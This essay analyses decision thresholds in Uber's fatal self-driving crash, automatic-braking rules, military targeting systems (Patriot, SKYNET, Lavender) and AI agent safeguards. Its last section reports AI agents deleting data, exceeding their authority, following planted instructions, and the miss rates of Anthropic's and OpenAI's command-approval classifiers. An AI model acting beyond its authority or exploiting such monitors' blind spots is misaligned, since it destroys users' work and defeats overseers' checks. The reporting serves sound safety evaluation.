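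### Why Uber suppressed braking

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The concern was reasonable because following traffic was a hazard. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and had been rear-ended in 25 of them. The board did not report how many of those 25 followed hard braking, so the figure does not show whether false alarms caused any of them.

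Business Insider investigated Uber in 2018, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It reported that in November 2017 a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Uber used that term for incidents such as a car braking too hard or jerking forcefully, according to CityLab (2018). Two days after the request, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They argued that such manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention.

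The timing suggests that the wish for a smooth ride played a part, but doesn't prove it, since the engineers gave safety as their reason. The email describes a blunter restriction than the one-second delay the NTSB found four months later, and Business Insider does not explain how one led to the other. Still, the email shows that someone wrote down a reason for limiting emergency braking. The passage Business Insider quotes discusses the danger of braking unnecessarily but doesn't estimate how often the car would fail to brake for a person.

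The engineers relied on the operator to cover that second error, and a dependable backup would have justified a stricter threshold. But Uber had weakened that backup in September and October 2017 by cutting the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Shortly before the crash, a lead safety driver sent the head of the unit a long list of complaints about the programme, and drivers' main grievance was the move to a single operator.

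The car gave the operator no alert when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the software as alerting the driver while it suppressed braking, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* places the alarm at the end of the one-second suppression, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for even an attentive operator to use. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down. A human check needs both time and attention (see the discussion of human approval), and Uber's design left the operator no time once the software had recognised the danger.

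### Findings, changes and recommendations

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The board accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because together they removed layers of protection.

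Uber's self-driving unit had no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also filled that role, with no experience in safety management. The unit did have a technical system safety team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. But the NTSB's main report describes no review of the one-second delay, names nobody who approved it and gives no false alarm rate that would justify it. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the relative weight that the delay implicitly gave to false alarms and missed hazards.

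When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made these changes, among others:

- The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even if that would only soften a crash.
- Deceleration could build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks.
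- Volvo's braking system stayed on, after engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and programmed the brakes to handle conflicting commands.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber had shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect, before removing it. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That weakens the case for the original delay, but it does not show that the 2018 software could have done without the delay at 45 mph, because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph and the software had improved in the meantime. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber had planned some of the changes before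 her death, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The board recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them. It asked Arizona to have experts review testing applications, including plans for dealing with inattentive operators, and asked an association of state officials to encourage other states to do the same. Arizona's earlier oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice. The board also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. It closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which notes that another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

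None of these recommendations specifically requires a developer to disclose its braking limits or the error rates they produce. A reviewer might ask for this information, but only after learning that a setting such as action suppression existed.

Badly chosen reporting rules can encourage companies to set less safe thresholds. California requires developers to report how often their software hands control back to a person or a person takes over. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the software hand back control less readily, which might keep it driving in situations it cannot handle. Uber's limit on "bad experiences" created a similar incentive, because a car that never brakes hard would score well even though it would not brake hard for a person in the road.

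### Braking rules for new cars

Uber broke no federal safety standard when it switched off Volvo's braking system, because none required such a system. Standard No. 127, the US braking rule described earlier, will require one in new cars. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, in daylight or darkness. Uber's car was travelling just within the pedestrian range. A production car with the same delay and limits would probably fail the tests.

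The standard's two false-activation tests are the steel-plate test described earlier and one in which the car passes between two parked vehicles. The limit in both is 0.25 g of added braking, about a third of Uber's cap. These tests rule out some crude ways of passing the standard's other tests, such as braking hard for every metal object. But manufacturers know both scenes in advance and can tune their software to them. A few successful runs are also weak evidence about the false positive rate on ordinary roads. By the 3/n rule, establishing that rate would take thousands of varied scenes.

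The rule is therefore much stricter about missed braking than about needless braking, and the industry has objected to that balance. Manufacturers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. According to its Federal Register notice, the agency made small changes that November, denied the other requests and kept the September 2029 deadline. The alliance's president called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers. In January 2025 the alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reconsidered the standard.

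In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency finalizes the change. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and manufacturers needed time to make it reliable. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it confusing that the government was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

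When NHTSA adopted the rule, the agency estimated that each year at least 360 fewer people would die in crashes and over 24,000 fewer would be injured. By that estimate, a two-year delay would result in about 720 more deaths, or fewer if some manufacturers complied early. Morrison's statement contains no estimate of the crashes that unreliable braking would cause, so it does not show that the delay would prevent more harm than it causes.

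### Recalls for phantom braking

NHTSA can also act after a car is on the road if needless braking, often called phantom braking, amounts to a safety defect. In 2015 Honda recalled some Acura models because their braking systems could mistake metal fences or guardrails for obstacles. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla fixed the fault with another update.

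In both cases the manufacturer could identify a fault and repair it. A threshold that is too low is harder to treat as a defect, because the car is working as its engineers intended. The Tesla inquiry, for instance, ended with a judgement that the hazard was low and did not set a limit on needless stops per mile. Manufacturers therefore have a numerical limit on braking in two staged test scenarios, but for ordinary roads they have to judge how much phantom braking drivers and regulators will accept.

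## Inquiries, leaks and testimony about weapons and targeting

Armed forces rarely publish how their weapons and targeting software distinguish enemies from everyone else, so most public evidence comes from accident inquiries, leaked documents and anonymous insiders. Inquiries are usually the most reliable of these because investigators can examine wreckage and question people on all sides.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

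Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The battery used Patriot, a system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a British board of inquiry had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

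The computer compared each object's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Failure to answer an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), counted towards a match. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which in effect set a low decision threshold. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

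The ministry's summary does not name the people who chose the criteria or explain why nobody narrowed them for this war. Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that the "wide classification criteria" were one of several contributing factors.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the jet's destruction, which would include the missile's flight.) The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify the jet. But if a real missile had been heading for their radar, a delay might have killed them.

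Several other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The board listed all three as contributory factors. Its summary is good evidence that the broad criteria contributed to the deaths, but it contains no estimate of how many real missiles narrower criteria would have missed, so nobody can use it to work out the best setting.

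*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. If so, the people who wrote the procedures and programmed the criteria had largely determined the crew's response in advance.

In April 2003 Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three groups offers little protection if they all rely on the same misleading data.

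The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, successfully in at least eight cases. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% per flight. However, those two aircraft made up about 18% of the 11 targets Patriot engaged. The two percentages differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

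The board concluded that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks, which made it poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It acknowledged that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The full report is classified. Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, New Lines Magazine reports. Both crew members ejected safely.

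### The SKYNET slides

A leak can reveal numbers that an inquiry leaves out, but usually without the context needed to interpret them. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated June 2012, that Edward Snowden leaked. They describe an experiment to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders from records of how people in Pakistan used their phones and where they travelled. The analysts knew of seven couriers and had about 55 million phones to search.

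They tested several methods by hiding one courier at a time, training the software on the rest, and checking how highly it scored the hidden one. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. The simplest method measured how closely a phone's use resembled the couriers' average. A more complex one, a random forest, combined the outputs of many decision trees. The table takes each method's false positive rate at a threshold that misses half of the couriers and applies it to all 55 million phones.

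| Method | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The extra training data came from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Even with the best method, most flagged phones would probably belong to the wrong people. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the software would flag 500 of them and 4,400 others, so about 10% of the flagged phones would be couriers' phones. If only 100 belonged to couriers, the figure would be about 1%.

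The 50% miss rate was a way to compare methods, and the deck contains no proposed threshold for acting. According to one slide, the algorithms achieve very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on the action. An analyst looking for leads might accept nine wrong phones for every right one, because a closer look can rule most of them out, but the same list would be indefensible as a basis for killing people.

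Both rates are uncertain. The detection rate of about half was measured on only seven couriers, so the true rate could be from roughly 10% to 90%. The false positive rate of 0.008% means 8 phones out of 100,000, so with sampling error alone, the number of wrongly flagged phones in the whole population could be between about 1,900 and 8,700.

Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports a more basic criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the results were worthless if the NSA tested the model on the same records it had used for training. The slides show that the analysts held out each courier before testing, which partly answers his criticism. They don't show whether the analysts also held out the 100,000 random phones. If the analysts didn't, the false positive rates are probably too low.

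The NSA's analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one. This shows that the software's results matched earlier suspicions, which could themselves have been mistaken. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to interview militants may well move like a courier, so the software could have detected a real pattern and still flagged an innocent man.

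Sources disagree about whether the results ever led to a strike. The slides do not support Ars Technica's 2016 suggestion that the algorithm might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". They describe the findings as preliminary and do not mention strikes, and an agency hunting for couriers usually wants to follow them to their leaders. A second deck from The Intercept lists the courier models as one of several kinds of analysis, alongside travel patterns and phone-swapping. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that officials probably did not choose targets from such a program alone and more likely combined its results with other intelligence.

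The error rate would still matter. If a high score leads analysts to watch someone more closely and read ambiguous behaviour as hostile, it can contribute to a death even if nobody uses the scores as a kill list. The courts have not settled the matter either. SPYSCAPE reports that when Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, sued over alleged attempts to kill him, the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed the case. The slides are therefore good evidence of what the NSA measured in 2012, but they provide almost no evidence of how anyone used the results.

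### Testimony about Lavender

There has been no public inquiry into Israel's Lavender system, and the army has not published its own test results. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Abraham reports that, at its peak, the software had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

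According to these sources, about two weeks into the war staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. If the other 10% were mistakes and the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

This 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which differs from the false positive rate in the NSA slides. If Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, 3,700 mistakes would be a false positive rate of under 0.2%. Critics of the system could therefore cite 10%, and its defenders under 0.2%, for the same errors.

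A 90% success rate means nine correct identifications for each wrong one. Leaving aside harm to bystanders, attacking everyone on the list would be justified only if wrongly killing someone were less than nine times as bad as failing to kill a militant. The 90% rate is also an average, and people who scored just above the cut-off were probably misidentified more often than those at the top.

The sources also said that the cut-off moved. The number of people marked depended on where officers set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and a broader definition included police officers and civil defence workers. One source said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it had run short of high-scoring targets. If so, the accuracy check no longer described the system in use, because a sample taken at one cut-off is weak evidence about the people added at a lower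 one. The army would also have set the threshold according to its demand for targets, when it should have used the estimated harm of each error.

Officers were supposed to approve each target. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The check could catch when the software had marked a woman, but it gave no independent evidence about whether a man was a militant, so it failed one of the conditions for meaningful approval discussed earlier.

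In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli army rejected this account and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to check every target independently.

Both accounts of the checks could be true, since the army described what its directives require and the officers described what people did. The accounts conflict on whether the software predicted who was a militant. The army's statement contains no error rate, sample size or review time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Similar accounts from several insiders are stronger evidence than a single account,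 but six people cannot establish how every unit behaved. Nobody outside the army has seen how staff decided which people in the sample were correctly marked.

Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports the concern about errors but doesn't measure how often they occurred. Mistakes may also stay hidden if the army records the people it kills as militants because the software marked them as such.

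### Bad information in 2026

No threshold can protect people when a system assigns high confidence to a wrong result because its data are out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. It killed over 170 people, most of them students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System, AI-powered software that combines data and helps select targets.

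Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people and attributes it to data in the system that was probably outdated. The software's exact role remains unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That seems a more suitable remedy than a stricter threshold, since a building still recorded as military could score high enough to pass any threshold.

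In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence prepared with AI had almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the error, and one source said the incident "almost started a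 war".

Nobody has published the intelligence report, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The story is therefore weaker evidence than the Patriot inquiries, and it does not show how often such errors happen. But it illustrates how a report's wording can keep a commander from applying a threshold. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. If a report states a guess about cargo as a fact, the commander who reads it has no probability to compare with a threshold, so whoever wrote the report has in effect already decided that the evidence is good enough.

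### Certainty standards without numbers

Military law and policy express thresholds for killing in words rather than numbers. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Read literally, this would require certainty, a threshold of 1. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes that many states objected to so strict a reading. It concludes that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack", as Just Security reports. That leaves the commander to decide what is sufficient.

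Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol. Just Security examined an earlier version of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which rejected any legal presumption of civilian status and called for commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. The department revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders are now instructed to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. This puts the burden of proof on the attacker, but the manual still does not give a probability that would meet it.

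President Obama's 2013 policy for US counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. President Trump's 2017 rules allowed "reasonable certainty" for some of these judgements, and President Biden restored the stricter wording in 2022. US media reported in early 2025 that the second Trump administration had relaxed the limits again. A new president can therefore change the standard of proof for these strikes even if the evidence analysts can collect stays the same.

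These phrases are as hard to interpret as "reasonable doubt". An officer who takes "near certainty" to mean 95% accepts an implied cost ratio of 19, while one who takes it to mean 99.9% accepts 999. Both could sincerely say they followed the president's policy. If a programmer builds the phrase into software, the number they choose becomes the policy, whether or not the president would have agreed with it.

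### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Even when a target's identity is certain, someone must decide how many other people a strike may kill. The laws of war prohibit attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They leave that comparison to commanders, and armies sometimes express it as a number of expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians.

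Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army told the Guardian that it assesses expected harm for each target individually and does not strike when that harm is excessive.

The cost rule shows how such a limit interacts with uncertainty about the target. Let b be the number of civilian deaths that would be as bad as leaving one militant alive, and let c be the number of bystanders the strike is expected to kill. If the target is a militant with probability p, the strike prevents harm worth pb. It costs c bystanders' lives, plus one more life with probability 1 − p, because the target may also be a civilian. The strike does more good than harm, on these terms, only when pb ≥ c + (1 − p), which means

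p ≥ (1 + c)/(1 + b)

With no bystanders, striking at a probability of 0.9 requires b to be at least 0.11. With 15 bystanders, b must be almost 17. Perfect identification would lower that only to 15, so anyone who thinks that stopping a junior militant is worth fewer than 15 civilian lives should reject such a strike however accurate the software is. On the figures Abraham's sources gave, allowing up to 15 bystander deaths therefore involved a far larger judgement about the value of civilian lives than accepting a 10% error rate did, although the error rate drew much of the attention.

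The sum treats all the deaths as equally certain and leaves out what killing a militant might achieve later in the war. A commander could fairly object that b varies from one target to the next, but a fixed limit for every junior militant would leave out that variation too.

### Policies on autonomous weapons

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many such weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It does not set a maximum error rate. The directive does not require senior review for some human-supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden missile attacks, a role close to Patriot's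 in Kuwait.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not directly govern software that only recommends targets or drafts intelligence reports. Contracts can fill part of that gap. CBS News reported in 2026 that Anthropic's terms for US government use let the military analyse foreign intelligence with the company's AI model, Claude, but require humans to make any decisions on targets. The testimony about Lavender suggests that such a requirement may achieve little on its own.

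US forces are expanding their use of AI. Keating reports that, around the start of October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI. There has been more agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. Many governments favour banning weapons that nobody can adequately control and regulating the rest, but the conventional weapons treaty's consensus rule lets a handful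 of military powers block any text. A ban would remove the need to choose a threshold for the weapons it covered, but each state would still have to set the level of confidence that other autonomous weapons must reach before they fire.

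## Measurements of AI agents that take irreversible actions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish error rates for the checks on their AI agents, which armed forces rarely do for targeting software. The stakes are also lower, because an agent that acts wrongly usually destroys data, spends money or reveals a secret, and few of these errors could kill anyone. The damage can still be serious. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which months of work disappeared.

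### How an agent comes to delete data

A language model only produces text, but in an agent, some of that text is commands that the surrounding software runs. The software returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. If the software has the password to a company's database or permission to make payments, one line of the model's text can delete the records or send the money.

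Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four ways an agent's actions can go wrong. The agent may do more than the user would allow, such as deleting files in its way. It may treat a shared resource as disposable. It may follow instructions planted in a web page or file. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

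In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type*). Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. When an agent deletes data that quickly, only a check before the command runs can prevent the loss.

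Developers can train the model to ask before it does something drastic. They can also add a separate classifier that approves or blocks each command. Users or their employers can choose settings that forbid some commands. Each of these checks sets part of the threshold for acting.

### Training a model to ask first

OpenAI trains its agents to take care with consequential actions and gives them a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop for the user's approval. The policy covers actions such as purchases and certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often two models caused harm in workplace software with and without the policy. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each had a safe solution.

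| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

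The written policy improved the older model's behavior a lot but Astra's only slightly. Much of the threshold has therefore moved from the policy into the model's weights, where people can't read it.

OpenAI does not state the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate how high the true rate of destructive actions might be. The table also omits how often the agents asked for confirmation and how often they did so needlessly. An agent that stopped before every step would get a perfect score but be useless. Without the rate of needless stops, the figures don't imply how many such stops are worth accepting to prevent one destructive action.

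To test more ordinary work, OpenAI simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as behaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Those counts equal about one task in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol, excluding anything the monitor missed.

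Agents' trained habit of staying within their authority seems to weaken over long sessions. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on a series of tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority often changed without the user saying so. The agents moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of samples when there were five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe.

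Anthropic's models have shown similar improvement on a test of destructive actions in live systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans now start in auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, and the company suspected that many users no longer read them.

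Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review the edits with version-control software, which records successive versions of the files. For most other actions, a second Claude model acts as the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. If three actions in a row or 20 in a session are blocked, the user has to approve actions again.

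Anthropic uses "positive" to mean a command that the classifier should block, so its terms are the reverse of those used for brakes and weapons. A false negative is a dangerous command that runs, which is a wrongful action. A false positive is a harmless command that the classifier blocks, which is a missed action.

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
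| Employees' ordinary commands | 10,000 | Harmless command blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real commands that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Dangerous command allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous command allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's engineers chose this trade-off. They made the first stage strict so that it would miss few dangerous commands, then added the second to reduce needless blocks without having to reason carefully about every command. They also tried rewording the instructions to catch more dangerous commands, but the drawbacks of every version they tried outweighed the gains.

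The 17% figure matters most and is the least certain. With 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the command or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes damage that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

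These figures allow only a conditional estimate of the implied cost ratio, because Anthropic does not publish the share of commands that are dangerous. Call that share d, and let r be the cost ratio, with needless blocks as the missed actions. Adding the second stage spares 8.1% of harmless commands and lets through another 10.4% of dangerous ones, so it reduces total harm only if

r × d × 0.104 < (1 − d) × 0.081

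If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, r must be below about 780. By the same method, using the full classifier is better than approving everything only if r is above about 5. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, these limits rise to about 7,800 and 48.

A needless block usually leads to one retry. A ratio of 780 may therefore be reasonable for a deleted file that a colleague can restore, but it seems far too low for a company's only copy of its customer records. Using the strict first stage alone would block actions often, which might drive users to turn off the checks. Consistent with this, Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip approval, and tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

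### The classifier compared with human approval

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on how well people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

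The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, so routine human approval would have added very little.

However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer responsible for a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often reviewers in the study refused commands needlessly. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command, so the catch rates alone don't show which reviewer was better overall.

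The high approval rate in ordinary use is weaker evidence of carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurred overall in either mode.

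### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit files in chosen folders but cannot use the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that decides whether the agent may act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, it would have asked 720 times.

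OpenAI chose the trade-off for reasons similar to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead people to approve commands they don't understand or to give the agent full access. They describe OpenAI's trade-off as conservative enough for the company's security teams and unobtrusive enough for its researchers.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that staff had approved in March 2026. It blocked the other 0.9%, but those blocks were needless only if staff had been right to approve the requests. Auto-review also blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far, including cases with irreversible operations.

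Auto-review also blocked 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions when the test covered running outside code and leaking data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as serious. They don't give the sizes of the test sets and report only one operating point, so readers can't infer a particular cost ratio from the figures.

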